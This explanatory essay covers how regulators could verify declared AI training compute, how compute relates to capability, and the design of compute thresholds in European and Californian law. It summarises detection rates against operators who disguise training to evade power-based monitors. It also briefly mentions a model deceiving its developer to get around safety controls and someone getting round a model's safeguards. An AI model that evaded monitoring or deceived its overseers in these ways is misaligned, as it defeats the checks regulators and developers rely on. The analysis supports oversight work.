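Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Five seconds of recording let them distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models new to the classifier. Against the hardest disguise they tried, the detection rate was 48 to 88 per cent, and an additional rule raised it to at least 98 per cent. Their disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69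 per cent. But they tested only a single chip, and an official would need physical access to the data centre and probably a permanent presence there.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method in which the verifier records a chip's current while it does the work the operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. The method doesn't require examples of disguised training. In tests on one H200 with a very small model, the monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an official would need a much lower false-alarm rate or could monitor only a sample of chips.

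The first recordings also have to be complete and uncontaminated. Kimpson's monitor raised almost constant alarms when the recordings left out some of the declared work, and it could miss training without any sign of a fault when they were contaminated. Verifiers can expose some of these faults by occasionally giving the monitor work they know to be training.

A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. About once a second, the chips in a large training run stop computing to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from this rhythm. The false-alarm rate was 1 per cent for each five-minute observation, or about three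 false alarms a day per building. Even with the most effective disguise tested, a day of observation was enough to detect at least 87 per cent of runs. However, all the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

These methods detect that chips are training, but not how many operations a run used or which model it produced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as they converge. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction because the model generates answers during training, which presumably produces power signals like those of inference. An official who relied on a classifier could therefore miss much of the computation that the European rules count as training.

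### Signed logs from the chips

Shavit proposes putting part of the monitoring inside the chip. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work and copy the part of the model in its memory. It would then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the copy does. The chip would store the hash or send it, with a digital signature, to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer would keep the copy, and an inspector could later ask for it and check that it produces the same hash.

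Such a log proves what a chip had in its memory at a certain time without revealing the contents. It doesn't show how large the run was, because an inspector can't tell from one fragment of a model how long the training had lasted. She needs the developer's training records to determine that.

The scheme depends on chipmakers to provide the software and secure hardware, which many chips already in use lack. Nvidia has used signed software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs, but Shavit's log remains a proposal. The software would also have to identify which part of the memory holds the model, and ignore jobs such as climate simulations. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to make it ignore such jobs and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. The newer classifiers might reduce the number of exemptions.

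### Saved checkpoints and partial retraining

Developers routinely save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training, and an inspector can use these to test a declaration. The developer gives her a transcript of the run, which contains the checkpoints, the settings and the training data in the order the model processed it. She picks two consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and compares her result with the later one. If enough of the segments she tests this way match, the transcript is probably genuine, and she can calculate the size of the run from it.

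The number of segments a verifier should check depends on how much of the transcript might be false. If 10 per cent of the segments are false, checking 22 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, because 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. If only 1 per cent are false, the verifier needs to check about 230. Retraining randomly chosen segments is therefore much better at exposing a badly wrong total than a small omission.

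Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original and still might not show whether the declaration is true. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid parameters. Even from the same starting point, results vary slightly because chips round their calculations and different chips add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these differences can build up over a long run. Over a short segment, they are small enough for the inspector to allow for.

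*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less compute than repeating segments and can help inspectors decide which ones to repeat. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Each checkpoint should therefore have an unusually low error on the data the transcript lists immediately before it. Testing 1 per cent of the data in each segment would take about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training.

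The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion training tokens. That run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual formula, less than a millionth of the European threshold. The test worked at that scale, and the effect it relies on was stronger in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters. But the test can't detect additional data that the developer left out of the transcript, whereas retraining can unless the additions are small. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and the developer can't fix the order of the data beforehand. This is a serious gap because developers now do more of their training this way.

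Gensyn, a company that builds tools for verifying AI training, has demonstrated retraining checks on a complete pre-training run. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues describe a 1.6-billion-parameter model they trained on 48 H100s for about a month. They fixed the order of every calculation, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. At the speed they report, the run took roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, about a 2,500th of the European threshold.

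Exact repeatability made training about five times slower than with standard software. At that rate, the 30-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take five months. Inspectors who accept approximate matches can avoid most of this slowdown. *Verde* (2025) instead has more than one party carry out the same training. If their results differ, a referee uses hashes of their checkpoints to find the disputed operation and recalculates only that one. The referee does little computation, but someone still has to pay for the duplicate training.

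Retraining exposes the developer's data, code and model to the inspector, far more than a bill or power meter would reveal. Gensyn published all of its training data, but a commercial developer would be unlikely to do the same. Shavit suggests using a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would load its files, the inspector would run the tests, and only the results would leave. Cryptographic proofs could in principle avoid disclosure. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites recent proofs for fine-tuning, but in 2023 Shavit considered such methods too slow for the largest training runs.

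A flawless transcript also leaves the official's second question open. As Shavit acknowledges, a company that publishes the transcripts of its large runs hasn't proved that it trained no other models.

### Inspectors and samples

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would pick chips at random from a register. They would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. The developer would then have to produce a training transcript that explains every logged copy of a model's weights. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip, because a single chip from an undeclared run could expose that run.

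Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for an undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations. Shavit assumes that the chips work at full speed, which gives the inspectors the fewest chips to find. The run then needs about 115,000 chip-days. Over 30 days it occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. Each of those chips has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one log entry in that time, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.6 per cent chance of containing evidence. If the inspectors check *n* chips, their chance of finding some is

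1 − (1 − 0.036)ⁿ

This reaches 90 per cent at 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, 60 chips a year would be enough. The calculation strictly applies only to runs that reach twice the stated size, because a log entry from before the threshold doesn't show that the developer broke a rule.

Shavit also estimated what it would take to detect runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021. Those 10 million chips would have about twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world in January 2026, so Shavit's estimate is not obviously out of date. But it assumes a complete register and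 working logs, neither of which exists.

The table compares the checks. "Tried" means used outside a laboratory or simulation.

| Check | What it can show | Access | What it exposes | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and electricity | Whether the chips could have done the declared work | Company or utility records | Spending and dates | Records are routine; no known use on a run report |
| Network and power signals | Which chips work together, and whether they are training | Network traffic, chip readings or a probe | Timing and scale of jobs | Network method designed for commercial platforms; power methods not yet |
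| Signed chip logs | What a chip held in memory at a given time | New software and secure hardware | Hashes | No |
| Partial retraining | Whether the declared data and settings produced the model | Data, code and checkpoints | Nearly everything, unless both sides use a trusted cluster | Yes, on a small public model |
| Chip inspections | Whether sampled chips took part in an undeclared run | Chips, logs and a full register | Little, if the chips go to a neutral site | No |

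### Looking for undeclared hardware

Inspectors can't sample chips that are missing from the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for them using satellite images and records from companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does. Cameras could then show whether anyone moves chips or tampers with the monitoring equipment.

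Scher and Thiergart add whistleblowers, interviews with staff and searches for unusual demand on the power grid. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts would supply around 7,700 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in under six weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. A thorough search would therefore have to include sites of that size.

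Training spread over many small clusters would be even harder to find through inspections. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblowers could remain effective, because many people would probably know about such an operation. Hundreds of thousands of older chips were already in use by 2023, and many can't produce the logs that Shavit's inspectors need. Together, these older chips set a minimum size for the runs that the system could reliably detect.

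Most of this research is about treaties between governments that distrust each other. A domestic regulator can require companies to keep records and punish them for lying, so it may not need to inspect chips to get a reasonably reliable account. That account would still have to cover more than the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

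### Estimating closed models from outside

Researchers with no inside access still estimate the training compute of models whose developers don't publish it. Epoch AI keeps a public database of such estimates. Its documentation, *Estimation*, notes that papers often don't report training compute directly, so analysts have to derive it from what the developer has disclosed.

The results can be very uncertain. In one 2026 analysis, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, and repeated the calculation with different values from those ranges to see how much the answer varied. It estimated that the Chinese company MiniMax spent $18 million on compute to train its video generator, Hailuo 02, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million.

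Epoch AI publishes estimates of the total computing capacity each of five leading developers uses, but these don't give the size of individual runs. To estimate that, an outsider has to guess how the company divided its chips. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents. A run that used 10 per cent of them for 60 days at 20 per cent utilisation would take about 10²⁶ operations, which is only just at the American states' threshold. A run that used half of them for 120 days at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 2 × 10²⁷, or twenty times as many. Both runs are consistent with the same capacity estimate.

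Outside estimates are also a poor way to find undeclared runs, because analysts usually start from a model that someone has announced. Epoch AI warns that its projected counts of models above 10²⁶ operations will probably be too low once that threshold falls well behind the frontier, since developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly. An official could use the estimates to question a developer that released a large model without declaring it, but would rarely learn from them about a model that the developer kept secret.

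## What the size of a run says about capability

Suppose the official has checked a developer's declaration that it used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train one model, and believes it. Under the laws, that number is a reason to look at the model. The reasoning is that more computation makes a model more capable, that a more capable model can do more harm, and that the largest runs therefore deserve scrutiny first. Each step holds often enough to be useful but fails in some known cases.

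### From computation to capability

Scaling laws are the main evidence for the first step. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors:

error ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the part of the error that remains however large the run is. If a developer divides its computation between N and D in the best way, ten times as much computation reduces the rest of the error by about 30 per cent. The predicted error falls from about 1.85 at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations to about 1.80 at the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Both figures are extrapolations, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted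 the formula to much smaller runs.

The formula doesn't show what a model with an error of 1.80 can do that a model with an error of 1.85 can't. Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, makes this one of her main objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which skills appear at which scale.

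Making models larger still seems to make them more capable. Anthropic's Mythos is larger than the company's Opus and Sonnet models. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the newsletter writer Zvi describes how Anthropic's models followed a clear trend on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, until Mythos scored above that trend. Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to human research, so the case doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods. The analyst Ramez Naam argues that Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend only because Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and had now caught up.

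Two runs of the same size can also produce quite different models, which a report giving only the number of operations would not distinguish. Before Hoffmann's paper, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, used about the same amount of computation but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60 per cent and Chinchilla more than 67.

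Hooker adds cases in which a small model beats a large one. For example, she points out that Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperforms Falcon 180B, released in 2023. By the standard formula, training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations for the Llama model and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the better model used about a fifth of the computation.

Not all such comparisons count against compute thresholds. Hooker also cites the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, from 2022, which a model with 8 billion parameters later outperformed. But BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, so its run took roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations, about half as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. The comparison is good evidence against a threshold based on parameters but rather weak evidence against one based on operations, because a small model can be trained with a large amount of compute.

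### Better algorithms

A smaller run outperformed Falcon partly because it came a year later. Researchers keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability by improving model designs, data and training methods. If that amount falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ⁿ after *n* years.

Estimates of *g* differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. It found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and other colleagues, uses scores on many overlapping benchmarks to place models on a single scale of ability, which allows comparison of models from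 different years even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates the gain at about sixfold a year.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, published a much higher estimate the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging method, and warns that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

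| Yearly gain | Computation for the same ability after one year | After two years | Time until it takes less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would in two years take just over 10²⁵, the European threshold. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would take well under that threshold. With a 60-fold yearly gain, it would take fewer than even the 10²³ operations at which the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose.

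The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper covers pre-training up to 2023. The MIRI analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training. It also tracks only the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far, and these records improve faster than typical practice. Some of the record-setting models learned from the outputs of much larger models, whose computation the analysis doesn't count. A developer who trains with popular benchmarks in mind will also look more efficient than it is.

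An official estimating what an average developer can do with 10²⁵ operations should probably use a rate near the lower estimates, but an official worried about the smallest model that could have a dangerous skill has more reason to look at the record-holders.

The rates may not apply to small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small experiments and could explain only a small fraction of the savings that Ho and Besiroglu had estimated. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, which saves more in larger runs. A company that trains at 10²⁴ operations may therefore benefit less than the table suggests.

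The rate may also change over time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with the research. Its figure covers total progress, including any growth in computation, so it can't directly replace a row in the table, but it is a reason to doubt rates based on data from 2023 and earlier.

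### Learning from a larger model

Distillation lets a developer skip much of the computation that produced the larger model's abilities. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, directly compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, one copy solved 47 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek fine-tuned another copy on worked answers from its much larger R1 model, and that copy solved 72.6 per cent. The fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples from R1 and other DeepSeek models, a tiny amount of data by the standards of pre-training.

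The second copy could not have existed without R1, so somebody still had to carry out the large run. Distillation weakens the link between a model's own computation and its ability, but the largest run anywhere is still linked to what smaller models can do some months later. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the cyber capability that closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI does not say how much of GLM-5.3's capability came from distillation.

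A compute threshold on the final run works badly for an official assessing distilled models. The European rules don't count the compute used to train the teacher model, so a distilled model may fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations even though its abilities come from a teacher far above it.

### Post-training and longer answers

A developer can also improve a model after pre-training with little extra computation. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys such improvements, including better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning, and estimates how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation on the benchmark in question, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, usually for less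 than 1 per cent of the original training cost. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶ on tasks that suit the technique.

These gains can come at any time. A customer can connect a model to new tools a year after release, long after the developer's count of training operations is final. European regulators count further training by the same developer toward the total, but not better prompts or added tools.

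Computation during use can also replace computation in training. The developer can let a model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or write many answers and pick the best. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) compared a small model given extra computation for each problem with a model about 14 times larger, with total computation held equal. The small model did better on questions it could already sometimes solve, but the larger model did better on the hardest questions, because extra attempts don't help much if a model never finds a promising approach.

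If both models had trained on the same number of tokens, the larger model's run would have been about 14 times the size of the smaller one's. At that ratio, if the larger run were at the state threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the smaller would be at about 7 × 10²⁴. Nobody has shown that the result holds at that scale or for dangerous tasks. But the result does mean that a model's ability depends partly on how much its user is willing to pay per question, which a training-run report doesn't cover.

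### From capability to risk

A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it. How much more depends on what its abilities can be used for, who has access to it and what safeguards are in place.

Biology models are the clearest exception to any general ranking of capability by the size of training runs. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly as much as a small chat model. That figure is a very poor guide to what a biologist could do with it. The revoked American order dealt with this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That seems sensible, but regulators have to know in advance which specialised fields need a lower threshold.

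Governor Gavin Newsom made a broader form of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier bill, in 2024. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’* (Jackson, 2025) explains that he wanted the bill to target risky models of every size rather than large models regardless of risk. He later signed SB 53, which still uses operations to define the models it covers. In the act's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation, according to AGORA's annotated copy, *California SB 53* (2025).

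The harm that new capabilities have caused so far is hard to measure. Epoch AI reported on 7 October 2026 that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary people, but it doesn't cover attacks on companies or governments, and a survey of common harms would not reveal the risk of a rare catastrophe until one happened.

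### A first filter

Heim and Koessler accept many of these weaknesses. They would use a compute threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, without claiming that those models are dangerous. Regulators would then use evaluations and other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Heim and Koessler argue against using compute to choose the safety measures.

If a filter of this kind selects a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money, and the next stage corrects the mistake. A dangerous model that the filter misses may get no further review. Hooker's objections are mostly about this second error, and a promise to look more closely at the selected models does nothing to fix it.

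The best answer to her is that regulators who watch the largest runs may get some warning of dangerous abilities before smaller developers can reach them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better algorithms: more developers can reach an existing level of ability, and the developers with the most computation can reach a new one. If that pattern holds, dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the largest runs. The lag Epoch AI found in cyber capability, six or seven months, would not be much warning for a legislature, but it could be enough for companies to patch their software.

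How well the filter defence works also depends on the law. European law lets providers contest a classification and lets the Commission designate smaller models, so both kinds of error can be corrected, at least in principle. None of the three state laws lets an official add an individual dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports the European arrangement better than the American one.

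### The Claude models below the line

A December 2026 post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish suggests that the American threshold may already miss many leading models. According to an aggregator's copy, he wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He did not name the models or give a counting method.

In 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison). The claim is plausible, since $30 million would buy about 4 × 10²⁵ operations at Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10²⁵. The company added that later models would be much bigger.

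At least one of them probably was. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations. It assumes a 300-megawatt cluster as fast as 200,000 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation for three months, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, also on LessWrong, uses the same figure for what it calls "probably Mythos 5". Both are guesses by outsiders, and neither contradicts McCandlish, since "most" allows for a few very large models.

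The missing counting method is a bigger difficulty. If several Claude models are close to the line, McCandlish's "most" could depend on the rule he used, such as whether he counted private synthetic data. His statement also covers only released models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) confirms that there are others, since Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models.

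If he is right, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for most of its 2026 releases, though the company publishes system cards anyway. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. Under California's definitions, a company can therefore be required to have a safety framework because of its largest model and still release a smaller, very capable distilled model without a transparency report.

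McCandlish also says that California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, found that the 10²⁶ line had left incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face out of scope. Public summaries of the report don't include that finding. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations on state standards, independent testing, incident reports, emergency shutdown and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* doesn't mention the compute line either.

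Such incidents could also escape the law because of how it defines what developers must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 sets a high bar, essentially deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Under these definitions, a break-in that injured nobody may not be reportable, even if the model took 10²⁷ operations to train.

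The two explanations call for different amendments. A lower threshold would cover more models, but developers would still not have to report a harmless break-in by any of them. A wider definition of an incident would still not cover the smaller models. California may need both amendments, but McCandlish's claim about the report, if accurate, would support only the lower threshold.

### Other ways to draw the line

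The table compares four changes to a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Trigger | What it would add | What it would miss | Cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations, large developers only | Mid-sized models from big companies | Efficient models from small companies | The same calculation, for more models |
| Company revenue or research spending | All of a big company's models, including small ones | Capable models from cheap teams | Low where accounts exist, but "AI spending" needs a definition |
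| Capability tests | Small models with dangerous skills | Models nobody tests, or that hide their abilities | High: testers, access and agreed standards |
| Regular revision | Newly efficient models, if the threshold falls | Whatever changed since the last revision | A yearly estimate and repeated rule-making |

#### A lower threshold for large developers

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵, and presumably many of the Claude models that McCandlish describes. If it applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, it would not affect universities and start-ups. The companies it did affect already calculate their training compute, and those that sell in Europe already have to compare it with the same threshold.

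David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ could raise costs. For a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, one more transparency report seems a small expense, particularly if the company already publishes a system card. Audits for every additional model could cost more.

Restricting the lower threshold to large developers would leave out a small company that distils a strong model at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Legislators would also need to keep the 10²⁶ threshold for everyone else, because otherwise a small company with an enormous model would lose the duties it has now. Even for large companies, the lower threshold would help only temporarily. At the rates above, a model with the abilities of today's 10²⁶ run could fall below it seven months to two years from now.

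#### Revenue and research spending

Some proposals would regulate the company, regardless of the size of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), partly because many risks come from a company's research as a whole and partly because it is harder to redesign a company than a model to avoid a threshold.

A proposed ballot initiative in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how such a test might look. It lists alternative measures of a company's scale:

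- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, or in revenue from AI products
- a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a figure that a new commission sets
- more than 500 employees in AI work

The company must also control systems above a capability threshold. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which reviews initiatives for California's voters, the seven-member commission would define that threshold.

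Like the spending test in the FRONTIER Act, these tests would cover companies with few sales. They would also include every model from a covered company, however small its final training run. But a firm could meet the scale requirement by spending $500 million a year on AI for warehouse robots, which is presumably why the initiative adds the capability requirement.

The opposite error is harder to correct. DeepSeek put the direct costs of V3 below $6 million. Whether the company would reach a $500 million threshold depends on how much of its research, staff and hardware the regulator counts, and a California official would have trouble getting those accounts from a private company in China. A conglomerate such as Google can also shift costs between AI research and other products in its accounts.

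#### Capability tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended basing thresholds on more than computation. Its approach, as summarised in Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, combines capability (for instance, benchmark results), the number of commercial users and the level of risk, with thresholds updated as the technology changes.

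A capability test would identify distilled models and specialised biology models that a compute threshold misses, and it would exempt large models that turn out to be harmless. But somebody has to decide which of the thousands of models in circulation to test. A rule based on capability therefore needs a first filter that is easier to apply, and training compute is the obvious candidate.

Testing takes a lot of staff and computing, and the testers need to be independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. California's expert group suggested that the state might license auditors and assign evaluations to them itself.

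The choice of comparison also matters. In June 2026, the White House imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after someone demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards and had it find weaknesses in code. According to Zvi's *AI #173*, the older models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily find the same weaknesses. If so, the demonstration showed an ability that the public already had. A good capability trigger would be based on what a model adds to the tools already available, so testers have to keep testing the old models too.

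In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to move resources to safer work if they cross it. This threshold would apply whether the capability came from one large run or many small improvements. To use it, officials would need much better information from inside the companies than a run report gives them.

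#### Revising the number

Legislators could also keep the compute threshold and let a regulator update it. They would have to decide its purpose, because the two obvious aims require moving it in opposite directions.

To cover every model at least as capable as one from a 10²⁶ run today, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it has to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. The threshold has to rise, however, if it is meant to cover only the leading developers. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported, a run at the frontier today will be a sixteenth of the frontier's size in two years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so more companies will be able to afford a run above any fixed threshold.

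The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, which suits the aim of following the leaders and rules out the other aim. California's yearly review could recommend raising or lowering the state's threshold, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

A falling threshold would gradually cover the small developers that the original threshold exempted. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations costs about $8 million, and cheaper chips will lower that further. The regulator would also need a reasonably good estimate of algorithmic progress. If it lowered the threshold threefold every year while algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year, it would be 8,000 times too high.

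## What reports say about data and training methods

Training runs of the same size fall on the same side of any compute threshold. Researchers have tested how much such runs can differ when little besides the training text changes. Some of their models learned much less about hazardous biology than others of the same size, and some began to give malicious answers after a little extra training.

### The same run with and without hazardous biology

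In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text. For the others, they first removed documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model processed the same number of tokens.

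The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for specialist terms and passed about 92 per cent of the documents. A small language model then judged the rest. The strict version skipped this second stage and discarded every document the search had flagged, which came to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final part. A mixed version did the same in the main part but used both stages in the final part, where it discarded 5 per cent.

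Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 per cent of the roughly 3.1 × 10²² in each training run. The European Commission allows a 30 per cent error in declared totals, so nobody could tell from a declared total whether the filter was used.

The researchers tested the models on a public biology exam related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Models can sometimes pick the right option from its wording alone, so the researchers dropped many of the questions where that worked. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

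| Percentage of correct answers | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, options together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard-related biology, options apart | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Both filters lowered the model's score on the harder version of the test to about the level of guessing, and barely changed its general abilities. The mixed filter did almost as well as the strict one, although it removed about half as many documents in the final part of training. The share of text a developer removes is therefore a poor guide to the result, and an official would also want the test scores.

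The filtered models also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, though only about an 1,800th of the original training. A filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied with the question. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the missing text may not account for all of the resistance to further training, because how fast a model relearns something depends partly on how its parameters are arranged. This dispute doesn't affect the scores in the table.

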